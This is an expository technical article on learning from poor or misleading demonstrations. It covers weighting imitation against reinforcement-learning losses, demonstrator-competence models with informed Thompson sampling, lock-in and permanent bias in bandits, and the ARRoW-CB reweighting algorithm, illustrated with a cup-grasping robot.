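# Learning from demonstrations that are poor or misleading when the learner does not know it

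## What it means to weight demonstrations, and how demonstrations can be bad

In imitation learning, or learning from demonstrations, a machine learning system acquires a skill from recordings of someone or something else performing it. The premise is that people can often show a task that they cannot write down as rules (Zare, Kebria and colleagues, *A Survey of Imitation Learning*, 2023). Many such systems also practise on their own and receive a score for what they do. Their design then determines how much weight the demonstrations get relative to the scored practice, and this weighting matters most when the demonstrations are poor.

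Suppose a robot arm has to put cups on a shelf. Several operators take turns steering it by remote control while software records the camera images and the operator's commands. Each recording is a demonstration. One operator is skilled, and another has shaky hands. A third lifts every cup by the handle, which works for people, but cups held that way tend to slip out of this gripper. Nobody noted who made which recording. Later the arm practises alone, and a sensor gives it a reward of 1 when a cup ends upright on the shelf and 0 otherwise.

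The literature usually calls the source of the demonstrations "the expert". *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines the expert as one or more proficient agents, but proficiency is in doubt here. "Demonstrator" is the neutral term for the person, program or model that produced the demonstrations, whether competent or not.

### The weighted objective

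A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (Mu and Su, 2023) describes two standard ways of finding a policy. Behaviour cloning treats the recordings as labelled examples and trains the policy to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded situation. Its usual loss (the quantity that training makes small) is the average of −log(probability that the policy gives to the recorded action). An example has a loss of about 0.11 if the policy gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. The formula does not include whether the cup reached the shelf. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on that outcome. The system acts, collects rewards and shifts its policy towards actions that brought more of them. Its loss, in its simplest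 form, is the negative of the expected reward.

A learner that uses both can minimise a weighted sum:

loss = (1 − w) × reinforcement-learning loss + w × imitation loss

Here w is the demonstration weight. At w = 0 the learner ignores the demonstrations, and at w = 1 it only clones them. In *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) train language models on exactly this sum and write μ for w. In *Bridging Imitation and Online Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, Jain and colleagues (2023) propose the same general form but put α on the reinforcement-learning term, so w = 1 − α.

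Values of w are hard to compare between papers. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) teach a simulated arm to stack blocks, multiplying the reward term by 0.001 and the averaged imitation term by 1. If these weights are rescaled to add up to one, w is about 0.999. This does not mean that reward hardly counts, because the reward term is in units of expected reward and the imitation term is in squared distances between movements.

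The demonstrations' influence also depends on whether the two losses are averages or sums. With averages, their share of the total weight stays at w however long the arm practises. With sums, the share of n demonstrations after t attempts is wn / (wn + (1 − w)t), which shrinks as the arm practises. At w = 0.5, a hundred demonstrations have half the total weight after a hundred attempts and 1% after 9,900. *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) uses sums and applies its weight λ to the learner's own feedback, so w = 1 − λ.

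### Other places where a weight can sit

A designer can give each demonstration its own weight. The system in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations with Self-Supervision for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) scores short segments of imperfect recordings. It drops every segment that scores 0.9 or less, which is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. It multiplies the loss on each remaining segment by its score and then by 0.1, so a kept segment counts roughly a tenth as much as one from the trusted set. According to *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026), the dominant approach to low-quality data in robotics is to filter out the worst data and re-weight the rest.

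Weights can also apply to individual tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model writes one at a time. Zhang, Xie and colleagues multiply the imitation loss on each token by p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model already gives that token. This factor is largest at p = 0.5 and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. It depends only on the model's existing probabilities, so it doesn't measure whether the demonstration is right.

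Other systems weight demonstrations by setting how often they appear in the training data. These systems store past experience in a replay buffer and train on samples from it. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019) uses a demo ratio, the probability that any one item in a training batch comes from the demonstrations. *MoDem* (2022), a method for control from camera images, lowers the share of demonstration data from 75% to 25% over 100,000 steps.

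A learner can also treat demonstrations as evidence about which action is best, and then their weight is implicit in what it assumes about the demonstrator. *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies* (2019) uses a simple model in which the demonstrator does the right thing with probability 1 − ε and otherwise acts at random. Suppose there are four possible grasps and ε is 0.2. The right grasp then appears with probability 0.85 and any particular wrong one with probability 0.05, so each recording of a grasp multiplies the odds that it is the right one, rather than any particular alternative, by 17. With ε at 0.5, the factor is 5. Richer models replace ε with parameters for the demonstrator's competence, but assuming more competence still gives each demonstration more weight.

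A system may therefore give demonstrations a weight that nobody chose. Mu and Su describe a common recipe in which demonstrations go into the replay buffer and are the only data that later experience never overwrites. If the buffer holds a million steps and ten thousand of them are demonstrations, their share cannot fall below 1%, however long the system practises. Another case is training by imitation first and by reward afterwards, which Zhang, Xie and colleagues interpret as a schedule with w = 1 and then w = 0. The demonstrations still have an effect when w = 0, because the second stage starts with the policy they shaped.

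Designers who lower w over time often do so on a fixed schedule. In one method that Mu and Su cover, the imitation term shrinks by a constant factor at every iteration. The designers assume that demonstrated actions are at least as good as the policy's own at first, and they don't want the demonstrations to bias learning later. The schedule includes no check on whether that assumption holds.

### Noisy, systematically wrong and adversarial demonstrations

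Noisy demonstrations contain random errors that favour no particular wrong action. An operator with shaky hands sometimes closes the gripper too early, too late or off to one side. If she makes mistakes in a fifth of her recordings, the correct grasp is still by far the most common, and more recordings make that clearer.

The operator who always lifts by the handle produces systematically wrong demonstrations, which consistently favour a wrong action with no intent to harm. More recordings make the problem worse. If the learner assumes that errors are random and ε is 0.2, each of his demonstrations multiplies the odds for the handle by 17, and five bring them to about 1.4 million to one, even though all five record the same habit. Competent demonstrators can also be systematically wrong. In an example from Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues, editors label the articles that a website should show,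 and the site then measures how long readers stay. The editors may be good at their job and still differ from the readers in a consistent way. A mismatch between the demonstrator's body and the robot's has a similar effect, and *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) counts motions that the robot cannot physically execute among the ordinary defects of demonstration data.

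Noise is not sharply distinct from other kinds of bad demonstration. The 2019 Bayesian study compares errors that fall anywhere with errors that always fall on one type of object, both at a rate of 20%.

Adversarial demonstrations come from someone who wants the learner to fail. A person with access to the storage might alter only the recordings with red cups, so that the arm lets go early, and leave the rest flawless. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal definition in which an adversary takes pairs of situations and actions from an optimal demonstrator, picks any fraction below one half, and overwrites those pairs with arbitrary values. The limit of one half makes sense because once there are as many altered pairs as genuine ones, the learner cannot tell from the recordings alone which to follow. Since the new values can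 be anything, the definition covers accidents as well as attacks, provided they affect fewer than half of the pairs. If the only operator is the one who lifts by the handle, every pair is wrong and the definition does not apply.

### Slower learning, lock-in and permanent bias

A bandit problem is a simplified version of the task that shows how these faults do harm. The learner repeatedly chooses among fixed options, called arms, each with an unknown average reward, and sees only the result of the arm it chose. In the contextual version, it first sees some information about the case at hand. Suppose the robot can lift a cup by the body, which succeeds 90% of the time, or by the handle, which succeeds 40% of the time. Regret is the reward lost over a run compared with always acting optimally, so every lift by the handle adds 0.5 to it.

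Now suppose that every demonstration shows the handle and that, after long practice, the robot has both success rates exactly right. Let p be the probability that its policy picks the handle. With averaged losses, the objective is (1 − w)(0.5p − 0.9) − w log p, which is smallest at p = w / (0.5(1 − w)), up to a ceiling of 1. At w = 0.1, the robot still uses the handle in 22% of its attempts and loses about 11 cups per hundred as a result. At w = 1/3 or above, it always uses the handle. More practice cannot help, because the robot already knows both success rates and the objective still rewards copying. This is permanent bias, and regret grows linearly for as long as w stays fixed. Nair and colleagues point to this problem in their own method, where a plain imitation loss leaves the policy "always tied back to the demonstrations". They add a reward gate, which applies the loss only where estimated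 reward supports the demonstrated action.

If we use sums instead of averages, the same hundred bad demonstrations do much less harm at the same w = 0.5. The minimum is now at p = 200/t, so the robot uses the handle a fifth of the time after a thousand attempts and 2% of the time after ten thousand. Regret keeps rising, but ever more slowly, and the average loss per attempt goes to zero. The demonstrations slow learning and cause the robot to drop more cups along the way, but the policy ends up where it would have without them.

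Both calculations assume that the robot finds out how good the body grasp is, but it may not. Suppose the recordings include outcomes, and two hundred of them show lifts by the body on a day when the gripper pads were worn, with a success rate of 20%. The robot starts from those figures, prefers the handle, and sees it succeed 40% of the time, as expected. Lifts by the handle give no information about lifts by the body, so the 20% estimate stands. This is lock-in, a state in which misleading demonstrations stop the learner from trying the action that would correct it. Many bandit algorithms give a bonus to options with few trials to avoid this, but after two hundred recorded attempts the body grasp looks well explored and its bonus is small. Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues build a two-armed example on this mechanism. Lock-in can end if the bonus grows large enough or the learner makes some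 choices at random, but this may take a very long time. Forcing the robot to try both grasps would fix lock-in but not permanent bias, which calls for a smaller w.

### What it means that the learner does not know

*Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Du and Xu, 2023) describes a setting in which only an unknown fraction of the demonstrations is optimal and no label marks which ones. Here, the learner "does not know" in the sense that it has the recordings and a weight above zero, but nothing else in its input indicates that the weight is too high. Sorting the recordings by hand would solve the problem where people can do it, but Zare and colleagues consider this often impractical because of the labour, and large collections from many contributors inevitably mix levels of skill.

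A learner can still get indirect evidence that demonstrations are poor. Its own rewards may contradict them. Some recordings also include the rewards that the demonstrator received, and *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (2018) notes that a method can use these to detect poor behaviour. A system that only clones behaviour has neither kind of reward, so it can use only disagreement among the demonstrations.

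Setting w = 0 removes the danger of bad demonstrations. In the bandit setting of Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues, a learner that discards the editors' labels and relies on its readers still brings its average regret towards zero. But it loses the head start that demonstrations can give, and some tasks depend on that almost entirely. If a task takes six correct steps in a row and a random movement gets each one right one time in ten, a learner acting at random will need about a million tries on average to earn its first reward. Ignoring demonstrations is also safe only if the reward measures the right thing. Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues also consider a translation service in which professional translations are the truth and user satisfaction is a rough stand-in for it. A learner that ignored the professional translations would be discarding the better source.

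The evidence comes in several forms, which support different conclusions. A theorem covers every demonstrator that meets its assumptions, including the worst one, but the assumptions can be demanding. Liu and colleagues, for example, assume a finite list of candidate policies that includes the optimal demonstrator's policy. In simulated tasks, the experimenter knows the right answer and can make the demonstrations worse step by step, so cause and effect are clear, but the errors are invented. Training runs on language models test large systems in actual use. Zhang, Xie and colleagues take their demonstrations from an expert model, DeepSeek-R1, which writes differently from the model in training, so their results are better evidence about mismatch than about outright error. Robot data collected by humans contain the mistakes that people really make. Studies such as *An Efficient Metric for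 Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) try to rank recordings of mixed quality, but there is seldom an independent record of which ones are bad.

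## A learner that estimates how competent the demonstrator is

A designer can let the learner estimate how competent the demonstrator is instead of fixing w by hand. *Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning* (Hao, Jain and colleagues, 2023) developed this approach for bandit problems. *Bridging Imitation and Online Reinforcement Learning* (Hao and colleagues) extended it to tasks with many steps, and *Informed Posterior Sampling* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to tasks that never restart. The approach handles random mistakes well. Its protection against consistent mistakes depends on a quantity that the learner can hardly estimate, and all three papers assign zero probability to a demonstrator who deliberately picks bad actions.

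### Deliberateness and knowledgeability

In this model the demonstrator has a believed value b(a) for every action a, and picks a with probability

P(a) = exp(β b(a)) / Σ exp(β b(a′))

where the sum runs over all the available actions. This formula is a softmax. The parameter β is the demonstrator's deliberateness, or how reliably it picks the action it believes best. Suppose an operator knows the success rates of the two cup grasps, 90% for the body and 40% for the handle. At β = 0 she picks either grasp half the time. At β = 1 she picks the body 62% of the time, and at β = 10 she picks it 99.3% of the time. Unlike the simple error rate ε, the softmax makes expensive mistakes rarer than cheap ones.

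The second parameter, λ, is knowledgeability. The model sets each believed value equal to the true value plus a Gaussian error with standard deviation 1/λ. An operator with shaky hands has good beliefs but a modest β. The operator who always lifts by the handle has a high β and a wrong belief, which is unlikely unless λ is low. Hao and colleagues point out that a softmax over suitable beliefs can reproduce any fixed policy, so the formula alone does not rule out even a demonstrator who always takes the worst action. Such a demonstrator is improbable because the learner assumes that beliefs scatter around the truth, with a spread set by the value it assumes for λ.

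### From recordings to actions

The learner starts with a prior, a probability for every possible set of true action values. Bayes' rule then gives

posterior ∝ prior × Π P(demonstrated action | values) × Π P(observed reward | action, values)

Through the last factor, the learner treats a recording as ordinary data about the reward an action produced. Through the middle factor, the action likelihood, it treats the demonstrator's choice as a recommendation. If the learner assumes β = 0, the action likelihood is the same for all values and drops out. Hao and colleagues call this learner "partially informed" and use it as a baseline, next to an uninformed learner that discards the recordings.

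The learner acts by Thompson sampling. At every step it draws one set of values at random from the posterior, takes the action that would be best if those values were true, observes the reward and updates the posterior. The probability that it tries an action equals the probability that the action is the best one, given the data and the assumptions. It occasionally tries doubtful actions and almost never tries those the posterior has ruled out. The method is called informed Thompson sampling when the posterior includes the action likelihood.

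The softmax makes the exact posterior hard to compute. The practical version finds the single most probable set of values by minimising a loss with these terms:

- −2 times the log-probability of each demonstrated action, given the believed values;
- the squared error in predicting each reward, in the recordings and in the learner's own experience;
- λ² times the squared distance between the believed and the true values, plus a term for the prior.

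The learner approximates a random draw from the posterior by multiplying each demonstration's term by a random weight that averages 1, adding noise to the rewards and the prior, and solving the problem again at every step. In a two-dimensional problem where Hao and colleagues could compute the posterior almost exactly, this approximation had very similar regret to sampling from that posterior.

In tasks with many steps, the value of an action is the total reward from taking it and then acting as well as possible. iPSRL, the idealised algorithm in *Bridging Imitation and Online Reinforcement Learning*, samples a model of the environment from the posterior, computes the best policy for that model and follows it for one episode. Because the exact posterior is again intractable, Hao and colleagues also give an approximate algorithm, iRLSVI. Its loss adds an imitation term to the usual reinforcement-learning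 error, which is the difference between an action's predicted value and the reward plus the value of what follows.

### Assumed competence acts as the weight

Neither algorithm needs a separate w, because β already controls how strongly the learner imitates the demonstrator. The imitation term raises the value of a demonstrated action with a gradient of β(1 − p), where p is the probability the model already gives that action. At β = 0 the gradient is zero, as it would be at w = 0. At β = 10 it is ten times as large as at β = 1 for the same p, and it fades only once p is close to 1.

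The parameter λ sets how heavily the learner is penalized for a difference between the believed values and its estimate of the true ones. The demonstrations directly affect the believed values, but the learner acts on its estimate of the true values. When λ is large, the penalty keeps the two close, so the demonstrations also change the estimate. When λ is small, the believed values can change to fit the demonstrations while the estimate stays the same. Hao and colleagues note that the learner then disregards poor demonstrations automatically, but this only happens if somebody has given it a small λ.

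The later algorithms lack that protection. iPSRL assumes that the demonstrator knows the optimal values exactly, and iRLSVI sets λ to infinity for simplicity. Tang and colleagues describe demonstrators with imperfect knowledge, but their learner minimises a loss with only one set of values, which must fit both the demonstrator's choices and the learner's rewards. These learners can therefore interpret a wrong demonstration only as a slip.

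All the losses are sums rather than averages, so the danger is lock-in more than permanent bias.

### What the regret bounds assume

Each paper proves an upper bound on Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over environments drawn from the prior and over demonstrators who behave as the model assumes. The bandit bound has a main term that falls to zero as β and λ grow, plus a term proportional to the number of rounds times the probability that the best arm appears in none of the demonstrations. The bound on this probability shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations, but the rate depends on exp(cβ/λ), where c grows slowly with the length of the run and the number of arms. The regret bound is looser for a demonstrator who acts very deliberately on imperfect beliefs, because such a demonstrator may repeat one mistaken choice and never show the best arm.

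Hao and colleagues show that iPSRL's regret goes to zero exponentially fast as the number of demonstrated episodes grows. Their proof estimates the optimal policy from the most frequent demonstrated action in each situation, so that action has to be the right one. The required β is high. In a task of ten steps where the optimal policy reaches every relevant situation at least 10% of the time, the demonstrator can be wrong on at most about 0.4% of actions. Tang and colleagues only need a demonstrator who is right at least two-thirds of the time. They also show that, on average, regret grows no faster than the square root of the running time, up to logarithmic factors, even if the demonstrations are uninformative.

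These guarantees apply to random errors. An operator who lifts every cup by the handle violates the premise of both results for longer tasks, because the most frequent action is then wrong. In the bandit setting, such an operator is allowed but rare, so the loss he causes barely affects the average.

### Tests with the wrong competence

Hao and colleagues also tested what happens when the learner's assumptions about the demonstrator are wrong. In their bandit study, each learner received 10 demonstrations and then played 1,000 rounds, with results averaged over 100 runs. Partially informed learners gained little over uninformed ones, while informed learners gained more the more competent the demonstrator was. In one test, the true β was 10 and the informed learner assumed values from 1 to 20. Its regret rose with the size of the error but stayed well below that of both baselines. The informed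 learner also beat both baselines when the demonstrator followed a different rule, taking the action it believed best with a fixed probability and acting at random otherwise.

A similar test varied the assumed value of λ from 0 to 1, and the paper gives the true value as λ = 0.1. Since its other experiments vary 1/λ, the true value was probably 1/λ = 0.1, which describes a demonstrator with small errors in its beliefs. Informed Thompson sampling again outperformed the baselines.

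Deep Sea is a harder task, where a learner must cross a grid by moving right at every step. Each move right carries a small penalty, and only the far corner gives a large reward. On the ten-step version that Hao and colleagues used, a learner that moves at random goes right every time in only about one episode in a thousand. The demonstrator had a β of 5, and the experiment ran for 300 episodes and 50 simulations. iRLSVI's regret hardly changed as long as the assumed β had the right order of magnitude. It rose considerably when the assumed β was far too low, especially with few demonstrations, because the learner then stopped treating the demonstrator's choices as advice.

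Tang and colleagues report the largest gain, on a task called RiverSwim. RiverSwim is a chain of situations with a small reward at the near end and one twenty times as large at the far end, which the learner can reach only by persistently moving against a current. In the 25-situation version, the learners received 250 steps from a demonstrator with β = 3 and then practised for 100,000 steps. Regret was about 38,600 for the uninformed learner, 33,500 for the partially informed learner and 108 for iRLSVI.

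This contrast is between versions of a single algorithm. IMED-RL, a different exploration method, had a regret of only 314 when it used the same recordings as ordinary data, so most of the improvement on this task was possible without assuming anything about the demonstrator's competence. On a river with 100 situations, the assumption helped more. iRLSVI had a regret of 202, while IMED-RL with the recordings had a regret of about 4,600.

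The current version of the paper also includes tests with demonstrators that do not fit the model. Some have biased values, some are much more deliberate in some situations than in others, and some act at random 20% of the time. They earn between 46% and 83% of the optimal reward. With four such demonstrators and one mixture, each in three environments, iRLSVI beat both its uninformed and partially informed versions in all 15 comparisons. It beat IMED-RL with the recordings in 9.

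Tang and colleagues made a second mixture by pooling the steps of three demonstrators and sampling from the pool. With this data, iRLSVI had a regret of 38,532 on the 50-situation river, practically the same as the uninformed learner's 38,558. IMED-RL had a regret of 1,171 with the same data, so the recordings did contain useful information.

In the other result, the demonstrator was good but there were too few recordings. With 100 demonstrated steps on the same river, iRLSVI had a regret of 42,813, higher than with no demonstrations, and the 95% confidence interval was only ±1. The settings differed slightly from those of the main comparison, but with 300 steps and otherwise the same settings, regret fell to 206. A learner that stayed at the near end would collect about 5,000 units of reward over the run. In another of these experiments, a learner that did so had a regret of about 37,800,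 which is almost exactly 5,000 lower than iRLSVI's regret with 100 steps. So iRLSVI seems to have earned almost nothing in practically every run, not even the easy reward at the near end. The recordings probably drew it away from the near end without showing it how to reach the far one.

In all these tests, the demonstrator is useful overall and the learner is moderately wrong about it. A learner that assumes β = 1 or β = 20 when the true value is 10 misjudges how strongly the demonstrator favours good actions, but correctly assumes that it favours them. None of the three papers or their appendices includes a demonstrator designed to be worse than random.

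### Consistency can pass for competence

In practice the learner doesn't know β, so it has to estimate it. One method proposed by Hao and colleagues divides a constant by the entropy of the demonstrated actions, a measure of how evenly they are spread. For two actions, the entropy is 0.69 if the demonstrator uses them equally often, 0.33 if the split is 90 to 10, and 0 if the demonstrator uses only one. The estimated β therefore roughly doubles from an even split to a 90 to 10 split, and it grows without limit as the entropy approaches zero.

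This formula does not contain the rewards or the correct action, so a demonstrator who always repeats one wrong action would look perfectly competent. None of the papers tests such a case, but there is little doubt that this follows from the formula. The operator who lifts every cup by the handle would receive an infinite β, and the operator with shaky hands, who usually gets it right, would receive a much lower one.

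The estimate has a further problem in longer tasks, where *Bridging Imitation and Online Reinforcement Learning* suggests computing the entropy over all recorded actions, regardless of the situation. This suits Deep Sea, where moving right is always correct. But on a route with equal numbers of left and right turns, a perfect driver would have the same entropy as someone who turns at random, and someone who always turned left would appear more competent than either.

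The other method in the bandit study uses rewards. It estimates the value of each arm from the recordings, then chooses the β that best explains the demonstrator's choices given those estimates. It can detect a demonstrator who has shown several arms and keeps returning to one with a lower reward, but not a poor demonstrator who shows only one arm. Suppose every recording shows the handle, which gives a reward of 0.4. The recordings contain no data on the body grasp, so its estimated value stays near the default of 0. The handle then looks like the better choice, and a higher β fits the recordings better. Hao and colleagues found that this method performs poorly at large β because the recordings are so unbalanced. Both methods still beat the uninformed learner in their experiments, where the consistent demonstrators were also good.

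A low λ would protect the learner here, because the λ it assumes largely determines how much it concludes from the demonstrator's choices. For example, a demonstrator that always does what it believes best might choose between arm A, which pays either +0.5 or −0.5, and arm B, which it knows pays 0. If its belief about A has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 (λ = 2), a choice of B favours the negative value by 5.3 to 1. A thousand repetitions leave the odds at 5.3 to 1, since they all come from the same belief. If the standard deviation is 0.1 (λ = 10), the odds are about 3.5 million to 1.

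However, Hao and colleagues write that λ is "not quite 'estimable'". Even someone who knew both the true values and the demonstrator's beliefs would have only one such pair to compare in a single environment, and the variance of the estimate could be infinite. They add that an exact value is often unnecessary because the algorithm tolerated wrong values well. That is fair for the demonstrators they tested, but not for the handle-lifter, where changing λ from 2 to 10 turns mild suspicion into near certainty. To estimate λ, a designer would need the same demonstrator's record on many other problems with known answers.

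### Ten demonstrations of the wrong arm

A small example, not taken from any of the papers, shows how bad the outcome can be. The learner knows that arm B pays 0 on average. Arm A pays either +0.5 or −0.5 on average, and the learner considers these equally likely. Each reward from A has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. A's true average is +0.5, so A is the better arm, but all ten demonstrations choose B. The learner assumes that the demonstrator knows the true values and has β = 10.

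Such a demonstrator would choose B with probability 0.0067 if A paid +0.5 and 0.9933 if A paid −0.5. Each demonstration of B therefore multiplies the odds in favour of −0.5, the wrong hypothesis, by about 148 (e⁵), which adds β × 0.5 = 5 to the log-odds. After ten demonstrations, the log-odds for −0.5 are 50.

Only pulls of A can correct this. With these numbers, each pull lowers the log-odds by the reward it returns, which is 0.5 on average, so the learner needs about 100 pulls to get back to even odds. One demonstration counts as much as ten pulls. In the weighted sum, a demonstration weighs β times as much as one unit of the learner's own relevant experience, so w = β/(1 + β), or 0.91.

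A hundred pulls of A would be tolerable, but a learner using Thompson sampling pulls A only when it draws the hypothesis +0.5, and the probability of that is about 1 in 5 × 10²¹. It therefore keeps choosing B and loses 0.5 per round, an extreme case of lock-in.

The learner is certain because it assumes that β is exactly 10, so the natural remedy is to spread the prior over several values of β. The table shows the log-odds of the wrong hypothesis under four priors and the chance that the learner tries A in the next round.

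| Prior on β | Log-odds after 10 demonstrations | Log-odds after 100 demonstrations | Chance of trying A after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for certain | 50 | 500 | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |
| Exponential with mean 100 | 12.5 | 77 | 1 in 260,000 |
| 10 with probability 0.9, 0 with probability 0.1 | 9.1 | 71 | 1 in 8,600 |
| 10 with probability 0.99, −10 with probability 0.01 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1 in 100 |

Tang and colleagues use the exponential prior in their main experiments, and it is applied here by exact calculation. It allows for nearly random demonstrators, as does a prior mass of 0.1 on β = 0. If the demonstrator is choosing at random, ten choices of B have probability 1 in 1,024. That is far more plausible than ten slips by a competent demonstrator, so the log-odds fall from 50 to about 9.1. But each further demonstration halves that probability and raises the log-odds by about 0.69, so after a hundred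 demonstrations the learner is locked in again.

A demonstrator with a negative β favours bad actions, and one with β = −10 picks the worse arm 99.3% of the time. If A were the better arm, such a demonstrator would almost always choose B, so this hypothesis explains any number of these recordings equally well. The odds for the wrong hypothesis can therefore never exceed the prior odds against a harmful demonstrator, which are 99 to 1 (a log of about 4.6). The learner tries A after about a hundred rounds on average. If every pull then returned exactly 0.5, it would spend about 250 rounds on B in total before settling on A, although unlucky early returns could make this much longer.

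A competent demonstrator in a world where A's reward is −0.5 has the same choice probabilities as a harmful one in a world where A's reward is +0.5, because reversing the signs of β and all the values leaves the softmax unchanged. This is a simple case of a general result that a demonstrator's goals cannot be separated from its irrationality. Until the learner pulls A, only its prior can distinguish the two cases. The exponential priors in the papers give negative values of β zero probability, so they exclude the harmful case.

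### What the hedge costs when the demonstrator is good

Suppose instead that the reward for A is really −0.5 and the ten choices of B were good advice. A learner that is certain of β = 10 follows them and loses almost nothing. The learner that assigns 1% probability to the demonstrator being harmful tries A in about 1% of rounds at first, and less often on average as it gathers evidence. Its expected loss is at most 0.005 per round, or 5 units over a thousand rounds. By comparison, the certain learner loses 500 units over a thousand rounds when the demonstrator is bad.

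Doubting the demonstrator does little harm in this example, but it limits how much the learner gains from more demonstrations. Two consistent demonstrations already bring the odds to 98.6 to 1, so the next thousand add almost nothing. A designer with a large collection from a good demonstrator therefore gets little benefit from its size. The harm also grows in long tasks if the learner doubts the demonstrator separately in every situation. With a 1% doubt at each step, a random draw from the posterior agrees with the whole demonstrated route 78% of the time over 25 steps, but only 37% of the time over 100. Separate doubts therefore do the most harm in tasks like RiverSwim, where demonstrations help the most. A single doubt about the demonstrator as a whole avoids this compounding, but fits poorly if the demonstrator is wrong in only a few places.

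The learner can regain some confidence if it sees the demonstrator choose between options whose values it already knows. One correct choice across a gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds against β = −10 by about 148, which raises the cap from 99:1 to roughly 14,700:1. Such a test exposes a demonstrator who is harmful everywhere. But the operator who lifts cups by the handle would pass a test that used plates, because he makes his mistake only with cups, and an adversary could choose well on the test and badly elsewhere. The learner still has to assume something about how far the demonstrator's errors can extend beyond the cases it can check, and an impossibility theorem for biased data shows that some such assumption is unavoidable.

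## What can be guaranteed when the learner also sees its own rewards

A learner that estimates the demonstrator's competence has to assume something about the demonstrator. A learner that sees its own rewards can instead try several weights for the demonstrations and keep the one that works best on those rewards. Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues prove that such a learner is safe in the long run, however bad the demonstrations are, if no decision affects later ones. Later theorems show that, unless the learner knows something about how wrong the demonstrations can be, any large gain from good ones comes with a larger loss from bad ones.

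### Why optimism is not enough

The two-armed example of lock-in from Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues shows why an ordinary learner fails here. The example uses costs, so lower numbers are better. Arm 1 always has a cost of 0.5. Arm 2 is better, with a true cost of 0.5 − D/2, but its cost is 0.5 + D/2 in the n examples the learner starts with. Each of these examples shows the costs of both arms, without noise.

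The learner pools these examples with its own trials at equal weight, which corresponds to w = 0.5 with summed losses. It follows a standard optimistic rule called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". For each arm it computes

optimistic cost = average cost − 2√(ln t / number of observations)

where t is the number of the round, and it plays the arm with the lower result. The subtracted term is the bonus for arms with little data. At first both arms have n observations and the same bonus, so the learner plays arm 1. The average for arm 2 stays at 0.5 + D/2, since only playing arm 2 could change it. Its bonus does grow, but only as the square root of a logarithm, and it must exceed D/2 before the learner tries arm 2 even once. This takes at least exp(D²n/16) − 1 rounds. If n is of order 1/D³, the wait is exponential in 1/D.

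With D = 0.1 and 16,000 examples, the learner plays the wrong arm for at least 22,000 rounds. Doubling the examples to 32,000 squares this minimum, so the learner plays the wrong arm for at least 485 million rounds. It loses 0.05 per round, or about 24 million over that time, whereas the same learner without examples would lose about 1,600. The problem continues after the learner first tries arm 2, because the pooled average falls to 0.5 only once the learner has played arm 2 as often as it appears in the examples.

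Some random exploration helps only a little. A learner that picks a random arm in 1.25% of rounds plays arm 2 about once in 160 rounds, so it needs about 2.6 million rounds to outweigh 16,000 examples. If the examples had been accurate, however, equal weighting would have caused no regret.

### Choosing the weight from the learner's own rewards

Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues propose an algorithm called ARRoW-CB, short for "adaptive reweighting for robustly warm-starting contextual bandits". The designer gives it a finite set of possible policies, an exploration rate ε and a short list of candidate weights. In every round, the learner then goes through these steps:

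1. It sees a case, such as a reader's profile. With probability 1 − ε it follows the policies that it trained under the best-scoring weight so far, and with probability ε it picks an action at random.
2. It observes the cost of the action it took and divides this by the probability with which it took that action. It enters zero for all other actions. The estimates are then correct on average, because an action that the learner takes once in 160 rounds counts 160-fold when it happens.
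3. For every candidate weight w, it trains a policy to minimise (1 − w) × (sum of its own estimated costs) + w × (sum of the costs in the demonstrations).
4. It scores each candidate weight by adding up the estimated costs of the policies which that weight has produced. Each policy gets its score on a round that was not part of its training data.

The demonstrations affect the training in step 3 but not the scores in step 4. Suppose every demonstration shows a cup lifted by the handle. With a weight w near 1, the trained policy uses the handle and drops many cups. With w = 0, the policy learns from the random trials that the body grasp works better, and its score improves. The method needs both the random trials, which prevent lock-in, and the candidate w = 0, which prevents permanent bias.

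The scores must come from whichever source is right. In the translation service, that source is the demonstrations, so Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues give a second version of the algorithm that sets some demonstrations aside and uses them to score the weights. It averages each source instead of summing it, so that the growing amount of user feedback does not outweigh the translations. In both versions, a designer has to decide in advance which source to trust.

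### How much safety this gives

The regret bound depends on how far the demonstrations differ from the truth, which two numbers describe. The excess cost of a policy is its cost above that of the truly best policy. The demonstrations have similarity (α, D) if, for every policy,

excess cost in the demonstrations ≥ α × true excess cost − D

The learner does not need to know α or D. In a classification task, if a share p of the labels is replaced by random ones, α = 1 − p and D = 0, so the demonstrations are less informative but still favour the right policy. If a share p of the labels is wrong in any other way, α = 1 and D = 2p, so the demonstrations may favour a wrong policy. The two-armed example has α = 1 and the same D that appears in its costs.

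Let T be the number of rounds, n the number of demonstrations and K the number of actions. With probability 1 − δ, the average regret per round is at most

ε + 3√(ln(8T|Π|/δ)/T) + 32√(K ln(8T|Λ|/δ)/(Tε)) + min over w of (ln(eT)/T) Σ G(w, t)

where |Π| is the number of policies and |Λ| the number of candidate weights. The first term is the price of random exploration. The second comes from chance variation in the cases, and the third from having to find out which weight is best. The last term is the loss under the best candidate weight, where

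G(w, t) = (wnD + statistical error) / ((1 − w)t + wnα)

When w = 1, the bias contributes D/α however long the learner practices. Setting w = 0 removes that contribution, but the learner then gets no help from the demonstrations. When w is between 0 and 1 and α = 1, the bias contributes D times the demonstrations' share of the total weight, so its contribution shrinks as the learner practices.

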